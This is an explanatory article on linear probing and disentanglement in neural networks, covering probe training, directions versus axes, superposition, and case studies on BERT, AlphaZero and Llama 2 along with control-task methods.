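# Linear probing and disentanglement: finding what a neural network's hidden states encode

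## Hidden states, directions and axes

Linear probing and disentanglement are two lines of research into what a neural network's internal activity encodes. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Disentanglement research aims for a representation in which each number stands for only one interpretable property. Researchers pursue both because training sets a large network's billions of parameters automatically, and nobody can tell what a single parameter is for by inspecting it.

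Directions and axes are easy to confuse because some changes of coordinates leave the accuracy of every linear probe unchanged but remove the meaning of each individual coordinate.

### Layers, hidden states and readouts

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous one, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the network's hidden state at that layer, written h. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so geometric words like distance, angle and direction apply to it. In a small language model, d might be 768.

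A language model has a hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network, a transformer, first assigns a vector to each token. A stack of layers then revises these vectors according to the surrounding text. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier. A last linear layer turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because what a hidden state encodes can change from layer to layer, any claim about what it encodes has to be specific to a layer.

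A concept, for the purposes of probing, is any property of the input that a researcher can label: tense, sentiment, the truth of a statement. The simplest way to get from a hidden state to a concept is a linear readout,

w·h + b,

which multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. If the total is positive the answer is yes, otherwise no. A linear probe is a readout of this kind whose w and b researchers have fitted to labelled examples while the network itself stays frozen. Geometrically, w is an arrow, and the boundary between yes and no is a flat surface at right angles to it.

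The method came from neuroscience. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it to brain-imaging studies from 2003 and 2005, and dates its arrival in machine learning to 2016, when several research groups took it up. Neuroscientists call their version multi-voxel (or multivariate) pattern analysis. A scanner divides the brain into small volumes, or voxels. Researchers used to average the activity over a region and check whether it rose or fell. In pattern analysis, they instead treat each voxel as one dimension and train a classifier, usually a linear one, to tell from the whole pattern what the person was looking at. In an early success described in *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), Haxby and colleagues could still detect faces in the pattern after leaving out the region that researchers had thought was specialised for faces.

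Keeping the readout linear makes probing more informative, because an unlimited decoder could extract information regardless of how it is encoded. Ivanova and colleagues cite what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Any information in a late stage of processing must already have been present at the earlier stages, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina, but this would not mean that the retina recognizes objects. A linear readout works only if a single weighted sum can extract the information. This is only a rough proxy for what the next layer could easily pick up, since most layers are themselves nonlinear.

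### Directions and axes

A direction is any vector in the space of hidden states. An axis is a direction that involves only one coordinate, such as (0, 1, 0, …, 0). A space of 768 dimensions has 768 axes and infinitely many directions. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the word vector for "woman" gives a gender direction, which generally involves many coordinates.

Whether an axis is more likely to be meaningful than any other direction depends on the network's design. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If we multiply all the word vectors by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that come next by its inverse, M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the axes of the word vectors are now different, so there is no reason to expect an axis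 there to mean more than any other direction. The same holds for a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

The trick with M and M⁻¹ generally fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Training may then favour solutions in which features line up with the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis does not guarantee this alignment, so how far real neurons line up with concepts is an empirical question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons more useful as units of analysis than many researchers had assumed.

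### Three questions about a concept

Three questions about a concept can have different answers: whether a probe can decode it from the hidden state, whether the network uses it, and whether it has an axis to itself. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

A probe can show that a hidden state predicts a property, but not that the network uses that information. Testing for use requires editing the information in the hidden state, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probing describes an imaginary case in which a probe recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model probably doesn't use the count. Conversely, if an edit changes the output while a linear probe does no better than guessing, the network is using information stored in a form that no linear readout can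 recover.

Neuroscience offers an example of how little decoding can reveal about which information is used. In the primary visual cortex, columns of cells at most about two millimetres across respond to the orientation of lines. Classifiers can decode orientation from brain scans of this area, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns. The classifiers may rely on uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the visual field maps onto the cortex, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Scientists know that the brain represents orientation, but they can't say which information the classifiers rely on.

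Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give a formal definition that separates whether a concept can be decoded from a hidden state from whether the model uses it. Claims made under this definition must also specify the model, layer, concept and input distribution, because a concept can be linearly decodable under one combination of these but not another.

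The question about axes belongs to disentanglement. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), an influential review, set out the aim of separating the underlying factors that produce the data. An image, for example, results from the interplay of light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object. The review distinguished this aim from invariance, the older goal of making a representation insensitive to whatever is irrelevant. Invariance discards information, and it is often hard to know in advance what a later task will need, so the review recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little as is practical. Much later work adopted a stricter definition, in which a representation is disentangled if each axis depends on only one factor.

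### An example with size and colour

Suppose that every input shows one object, which is large or small and red or blue. Write s = +1 for large and −1 for small, c = +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the two factors be independent, with all four combinations equally common. One network has the hidden state (s, c); call this the aligned code. Another has the hidden state

((s + c)/√2, (s − c)/√2),

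the mixed code. It is the aligned code turned by 45 degrees (with the sign of one axis flipped, which keeps the formulas tidy).

| Object | Aligned code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| large red | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |
| large blue | (1, −1) | (0, √2) |
| small red | (−1, 1) | (0, −√2) |
| small blue | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) |

In the aligned code, the first coordinate is the size and the second is the colour. In the mixed code, each coordinate depends on both. If the first coordinate is √2, the object is large and red, and if it is −√2, the object is small and blue, but if it is 0, the object could be either size. Someone who saw only this coordinate would know the size of half the objects and have to guess the rest, so they would be right three times out of four on average. The second coordinate is no better for telling size, and colour is equally hard to tell from either coordinate alone.

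A linear readout of both coordinates has no such trouble. Take w = (1, 1)/√2 and b = 0. Then

w·h = ((s + c) + (s − c))/2 = s,

which is the size, exactly, for every object. The readout (1, −1)/√2 gives the colour just as exactly.

In the mixed code, editing a single coordinate can no longer change an object's size or color alone. Changing the first coordinate of a large red object from √2 to −√2 makes it small and blue, and no change to a single coordinate makes it small and red. *DSReg* (2026) describes the same problem in a representation whose variables mix an object's position with the lighting. This representation predicts the scene as well as a separated one would, but a controller that can change only one variable cannot move the object without also changing the light.

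The three questions can have different answers for the same property. If the rest of the network takes only the size readout from the hidden state, colour and size are both decodable in both codes, but the network uses only size. Each property has its own axis only in the aligned code.

A linear probe cannot read some concepts in either code, such as whether size and colour "match" (s = c). In both codes, the two matching objects sit at opposite corners of a square and the two non-matching ones at the other corners, so no straight line separates the pairs. A low score may simply mean that the researcher chose the wrong label. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. A stone's colour depends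 on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, which is the same kind of combination as "match".

### Why a probe's accuracy says nothing about axes

Nothing in the example depends on the angle of 45 degrees. Replace every hidden state h by h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace the readout's weights w by w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. Then

w′·h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h,

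so the new readout on the new hidden states gives the old answer for every input. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the rule to the case where the hidden states also shift by a constant vector t. The bias absorbs the shift: b′ = b − w′·t.

Every linear readout of h therefore has an equivalent readout of h′, and vice versa, so the best accuracy a linear readout can reach is the same on both. A probe trained without a penalty on its weights has the same set of possible predictions whatever the coordinates. Disentanglement is entirely about the choice of axes, which doesn't affect that set, so even a perfect probe score is no evidence for or against a concept having its own axis. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves the special case of rotations and adds the condition that matters in practice, which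 is that the probe must have access to all the coordinates.

Many probes penalise the sum of the squared weights, and Yao and colleagues note that the invariance then holds only for changes that preserve distances, such as rotations and reflections. If A shrinks the colour coordinate a hundredfold, the colour readout needs a weight a hundred times as large, and the penalty on it grows by a factor of 10,000. A rotation leaves this penalty unchanged, since (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have the same sum of squares. A penalty on the sum of absolute values does depend on the axes, because the sum for the size readout is 1 in the aligned code and about 1.41 in the mixed code.

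The rule also applies only to networks that have finished training. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that invertible linear changes to a network's inputs or activations affect training, so the coordinates training produces need not be arbitrary, even where a probe could not distinguish them from others.

Readout weights and displacements transform differently under a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, which matters when someone wants to change a concept as well as read it. If adding v to h makes an object larger, the corresponding step for h′ is Av, whereas the readout weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The matrices A and (A⁻¹)ᵀ are equal for rotations but generally differ for other changes. For example, suppose the hidden state is (s + c, c), where s is the object's size and c is its colour. The readout (1, −1) recovers the size by subtracting the second coordinate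 from the first. Moving the hidden state along (1, 0) changes only the size, while moving it along (1, −1) changes the colour too.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, add them to combine concepts, and scale them to express intensity. Elhage and colleagues write a hidden state that contains several features as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each Wᵢ is a feature's direction and each xᵢ is its strength. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses take this form, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) accommodates such features by dropping the requirement that each feature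 be one-dimensional, but keeps addition and scaling as the core of the hypothesis.

Both codes for size and colour satisfy the hypothesis, which, like a probe, doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But the hypothesis requires more than a successful probe. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes separability, which is all that a probe needs, from a consistent direction. Suppose that enlarging a red object moved the hidden state by (2, 2) and enlarging a blue one moved it by (2, −2). A probe could still separate large objects from small ones perfectly using the first coordinate, but no single vector would represent "larger".

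In superposition, a network stores more features than it has axes by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom appear together. In one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, five sparse features share a two-dimensional space by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one of them also picks up about 31% of its neighbour's value. A rotation was enough to give size and colour an axis each in the mixed code, but no rotation or other invertible change of coordinates can give five features an axis each in two dimensions.

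## How a linear probe is trained

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the frozen network once, saves the hidden states, and fits a small regression that predicts the labels from them. The regression is easy to fit, but whether the result means anything depends more on what the inputs look like, which hidden state represents each input, and which inputs the researcher holds out for testing.

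### From labelled inputs to hidden states

The researcher needs inputs with the concept and inputs without it, preferably in equal numbers and otherwise as similar as possible. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such a set for the concept of ambition. They collected 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had a language model write pairs of new sentences, each pair modelled on a template, with one sentence expressing ambition and the other not. For example, the model turned a line of dialogue about wanting some girls to understand something into one sentence in which Jake announces that he aims for a million followers and another in which Sarah posts that her followers need to see this. The researchers refined the instructions for a prompted classifier until it agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time, then used it to relabel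 every sentence. They kept only the pairs whose two labels still differed, which left 11,854 sentences.

Each input then goes through the network once, and its hidden states are stored. This saves time because fitting a probe takes many passes over the same data. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images a second through an image classifier but read the stored states of about 6,000 a second from disk.

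### Choosing the token

Each token has its own hidden state, but a probe for a whole sentence needs a single vector. Many researchers use the last token's hidden state. In models such as Llama, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. The main alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens.

For ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues got higher accuracy from the average than from the last token at most layers of Llama-3-8B. But the average reached 87% at layer 0, where each vector depends only on its own token, so much of that score must come from which words the sentences contain. The last token at layer 0 gave close to 50%, as expected from a single word or punctuation mark. The average also failed on longer texts. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences expressed ambition, the last-token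 probe's output rose and fell with the concept, but a running average did not follow it.

Whether to use the last token or average over tokens seems to depend on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared these methods for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The last token did better for truthfulness, while averaging did slightly but not significantly better for sentiment, perhaps because sentiment is spread over a whole review. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score did worst in every comparison. However, they had fitted the direction on last tokens only, so this was not a fair test of probes trained on every token.

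Attention pooling leaves the choice to the training data. In the version from EleutherAI, a research group, the probe gives each token t a weight

aₜ = softmaxₜ(q·hₜ + m·t)

and outputs the weighted sum Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ). The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Training sets q, which picks out relevant tokens, m, which favours early or late positions, and v, which reads the concept. If q and m are zero, this is the ordinary average. If m is very large, all the weight falls on the last token. A probe can also have several heads, each with its own q, m and v, and add up their outputs. Because the weights depend on the hidden states, the probe as a whole is no longer linear, although v still reads a single vector.

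An attention probe doesn't always do as well as averaging over tokens or using the last token, even though it includes both as special cases. Its extra parameters must be learned from the same limited number of examples. On one collection of datasets, EleutherAI found that averaging beat the last token and that an attention probe with eight heads mostly beat averaging. On another, the last token beat averaging, and attention probes were not clearly better than the last token.

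### The loss and the penalty

For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual method is logistic regression. The probe turns its readout into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training examples and y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The first part punishes confident mistakes. An example costs 0.01 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%.

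The second part is the L2 penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, often more than there are training examples. When there are more coordinates than examples, a flat surface can usually separate the examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit, since larger weights push every p closer to 0 or 1. The researcher picks λ by testing several values on data the probe has not trained on. EleutherAI tried four penalty strengths with five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the training data, checking on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for checking.

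This loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and two researchers with the same data and λ will get the same probe. Alain and Bengio saw the lack of convexity as a drawback of probes with several layers.

### Held-out data and AUROC

A probe's score on its own training examples is a poor measure of how well it works on new ones, so researchers split the data. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings such as λ) and 20% for the final test.

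Splitting the data at random is not enough if examples resemble each other. If a probe for "this city is in Europe" trains on one sentence about Lyon and is tested on another, it can get the second one right by having memorised Lyon. The remedy is to put all sentences about one entity, or from one template, on the same side of the split. Sadeghi and Becker did this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers, by assigning each question, with all its answers, to either training or testing. Even with a careful split, test accuracy may not carry over to other text if all the data come from one source. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, where one language model with one set of prompts wrote all the sentences.

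A common score is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher readout than a random negative one. If two positive examples have readouts of 3 and 1 and two negative ones have readouts of 2 and 0, the positive example has the higher readout in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the constant b, so it is useful for comparing directions, but a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify most inputs if b puts the threshold in the wrong place.

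When the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, there is a formula:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So d′ is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations.

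### A probe at every layer

Because probes take little compute to train, researchers usually train one for each layer and plot the scores. Alain and Bengio introduced this practice in machine learning. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because the probes take measurements without affecting the network.

In one experiment, probes were trained at each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, to predict a photograph's category. The probe error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%, at a point where the network shrinks the image and adds channels. Probe error fell in the same steady way in Inception v3, another image classifier.

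Later layers cannot add information about the image, so the error must fall because they change the format of the information, letting a weighted sum use more of it. Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising, since training directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable.

Two of their smaller experiments show a use and a limit of layer-by-layer plots. In the first, a 128-layer network with a shortcut past its first half trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped layers, which nobody could have seen from the network's loss. The second used a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% through its random layers, so an improvement across layers need not come from anything the network has learned.

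Probe performance also doesn't always rise steadily to the last layer. Alain and Bengio probed for the same categories that the network had to output. A language model has to output the next token, so its last layers need not keep truthfulness, for example, easy to read. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker measured an AUROC for truthfulness of 0.886 an eighth of the way through the network, 0.960 a little before the middle and 0.937 near the end. From three eighths of the depth onward, the AUROC varied by no more than 0.04 for any concept in any of their three models, so the exact layer mattered little. Still, trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one overstates the result somewhat, so the layer should be chosen using the validation data.

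### Three ways to obtain a direction

Logistic regression is only one way to get w. The two main alternatives need no iterative training:

| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | the w that minimises L |
| Difference of class means | Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ |
| Fisher discriminant | Σ⁻¹Δμ |

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state of the examples with the concept, and μ₀ is the average of those without it. The difference of means ignores how much the hidden states vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant accounts for this variation by multiplying the difference by the inverse of Σ, which gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. The resulting direction has the largest d′ of any direction.

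If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant. Logistic regression also approaches the Fisher direction in this case as the number of examples grows, though the two can differ when there are few. When a flat surface separates the training data perfectly and the penalty is tiny, logistic regression tends towards the separating surface with the widest margin on either side.

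The Fisher discriminant has a practical difficulty. Σ has a row and a column for every coordinate, and with fewer examples than coordinates it has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to its diagonal:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

When λ is very large, the covariance has almost no effect and the result is Δμ. A small λ gives a result closer to the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker tested Δμ and 13 values of λ on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probes generally had a λ close to the average variance of a coordinate within a class, and reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ alone.

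The change of coordinates h′ = Ah from the previous section helps explain why Δμ can do so badly as a probe. The difference of means becomes AΔμ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. Readout weights have to transform this way to give the same output. Δμ transforms like a displacement instead, so rescaling an axis can make it a better or worse probe.

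### A probe's weights are a filter

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the class averages are (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, so Δμ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Only the first coordinate differs on average between the classes, and the second alone can't be used to tell them apart.

The obvious probe uses only the first coordinate, with w = (1, 0). The two classes' average scores are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ = 2 and the AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

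The Fisher discriminant is

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/0.36) · (2, −1.6), which is proportional to (1, −0.8).

With w = (1, −0.8), the average scores are still 2 apart, since the second coordinate contributes nothing to the difference. But the variance of the score falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 · 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.36, and the standard deviation falls to 0.6. This gives d′ = 3.33 and an AUROC of Φ(2.36) = 0.99.

The improvement comes entirely from the second coordinate, which does not encode the concept. The two coordinates share most of their noise, so the probe uses the second to estimate the noise in the first and subtracts it. Someone who took large weights as a sign of where the concept is encoded would wrongly conclude that both coordinates encode it almost equally.

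Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first gives the best readout, so both get weights of equal size. In another example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The equivalent mistake with a neural network is to list the neurons with the largest probe weights as the ones that encode the concept.

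Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. A probe's weights are a filter. For a single probe, the corresponding pattern is

a ∝ Σₕw,

where Σₕ is the covariance of the hidden states over both classes together. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, with equally large classes, Σₕ has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.8, so w = (1, −0.8) gives a ∝ (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0). The second coordinate drops out, as it should.

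The Fisher discriminant's pattern is always proportional to Δμ. The difference of means is therefore often a mediocre probe but a better description of how the hidden states of the two classes differ. However, it includes every difference between them, not only those due to the concept. The filter and pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of real data.

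### Syntax trees in BERT

The early probes for language mostly targeted simple properties. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* traces the approach to two papers from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looked for a whole structure, the parse tree that links the words of a sentence.

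In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "was" belongs with "chef", even though "store" is next to it. In the parse tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away. Two words are directly linked when the distance between them is one, so a probe that recovers the distances between words also recovers the tree, except for the direction of the links.

The structural probe is a matrix B that maps every hidden state into a new space, in which the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them:

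d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ).

Training adjusts B to make the two sides agree for every pair of words within each sentence of a hand-parsed collection. On a new sentence, the researchers compute all the distances between words and connect the words by the tree with the shortest total length. A second probe of the same kind predicts a word's depth in the tree from the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖².

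Squaring the distance makes an exact fit to the tree possible. If every link in a tree is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, then by the Pythagorean theorem two words that are four links apart have a squared distance of exactly 4. Ordinary distances would not fit most trees exactly. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, reports that the squared version also performed considerably better.

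Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, two language models from 2018. According to the website Oliver's Notes, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links in hand-parsed test sentences from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of the larger BERT-large. The researchers found no comparable transformation for their baselines, which included word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence. This counts against the probe having simply learned to parse by itself. The trees were far from perfect, and some attached "the" to a verb, a mistake no parser would make. But subject and verb stayed close together even when Hewitt put several other nouns between them.

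### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) added training time as a second dimension. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers wanted to know whether it had nevertheless learned concepts that human players use, such as material advantage, king safety or a threat of checkmate.

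Labels were easy to get, because a conventional chess program can compute many such concepts from the board position. The researchers trained linear probes on each block of the network at many points in its training, and plotted the score for each block and training step. Each hidden state had 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, so they penalized the absolute size of the probe's weights, which drives most weights to zero. Many of the human concepts became easier to decode during training, and were easier to decode in later blocks than in the first ones. The plot shows when and where a concept becomes linearly readable, but not whether AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

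### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to predict numbers instead of categories. They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Meta's Llama 2 models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. For a numerical concept, squared error replaces the logistic loss, and the best weights have a closed formula, known as ridge regression:

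W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY,

where each row of H is a hidden state and each row of Y holds the latitude and longitude, or the date. The score is R², the share of the variation in the test data that the predictions explain. These are the results at 60% of the networks' depth:

| What the probe predicts | Names | 7B model, linear | 70B model, linear | 70B model, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
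| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden neurons, was barely more accurate than the linear one, so the linear probe could already read almost everything the nonlinear one could. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy. For headlines, probing the full stop at the end worked better than probing the last word.

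Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a high R² could be misleading. A network might have one direction for "is in France" and another for "is in Japan" without encoding where those countries are. The probe could then multiply each direction by the country's latitude and place every French town in the middle of France. The map would look good, but all its geography would come from the probe's training labels.

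To check, they left whole countries out of training and tested the probe on those. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. In the 70B model, the error on the world map rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the left-out countries. The probe tended to put such a country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot. Leaving out New York boroughs raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random. Leaving out entire centuries hardly changed the error for historical figures (0.115 against 0.119).

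So the evidence for a timeline is better than the evidence for a map. The paper describes the result on held-out blocks as weak evidence that the model represents the features explicitly, since a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across national borders could produce the same pattern. Probes trained without one type of entity mostly still worked on that type. For places, the error on the omitted type was 0.147, against 0.113 when the training data included it. Songs, films and books were the exception, with 0.271 against 0.159.

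Ridge regression also assumes that the network stores a date on the same scale as the calendar. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) drops this assumption and looks for any smooth functions of the date that a linear readout can predict. It found several at layer 16 of the 7B model, using 29,503 of the same songs, films and books. Release dates there seem to lie along a curve through several dimensions, and a single date probe measures only each point's position along one straight line.

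## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned from its labels. A large enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn almost any task from hidden states that preserve the whole sentence. Linear probes are more limited, but they can still memorise words. In part-of-speech tagging, where each word is labelled as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, most words nearly always have the same tag. A probe that identifies each word and has memorised its usual tag will therefore do well even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech.

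### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels that have nothing to do with language:

1. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. They gave this tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective everywhere.
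3. They trained a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict these random tags.
4. They tested it on other sentences. It could get a word right by having memorised its tag in training, but could only guess the tags of new words.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent:

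| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons has over a million. The extra weights raise accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so they mostly help the probe memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not fix this problem.

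Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes or layers than for measuring how much of a score comes from the network. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that this may explain its higher accuracy. The selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that the network contributes 26 points of the 97.2, because a probe trained on real tags may not need to memorise as much as one trained on random tags.

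Choosing the most selective probe can also miss information that the hidden states encode. In a test of finding the word that each word depends on in the parse tree, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for the simpler bilinear probe, although the hidden-layer probe's selectivity was −0.7. The hidden states probably encoded some information about syntax in a form that the bilinear probe could not use.

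*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. It extracted tags by prompting the language model and reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make prompting the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The hidden states encode which word is which, and that information is enough to look up a random tag.

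### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds information and a probe that learns the task. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, in bits, is never lower than H(T | R). The probe with the lowest expected loss therefore gives the best estimate, and restricting the probe cannot improve that estimate.

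The second step of the argument is more damaging to probing in general. Processing cannot add information about the input, so the hidden states can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence S does. They also contain no less if we make the mild assumption that a network such as BERT never assigns the same vector to two different words in context, because the sentence can then in principle be recovered from the vectors. So I(T; R) = I(T; S), where R now stands for all the sentence's hidden states. We know this before training a probe, and it would also hold if R were the sentence encrypted with a good cipher. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language that doesn't depend on the network.

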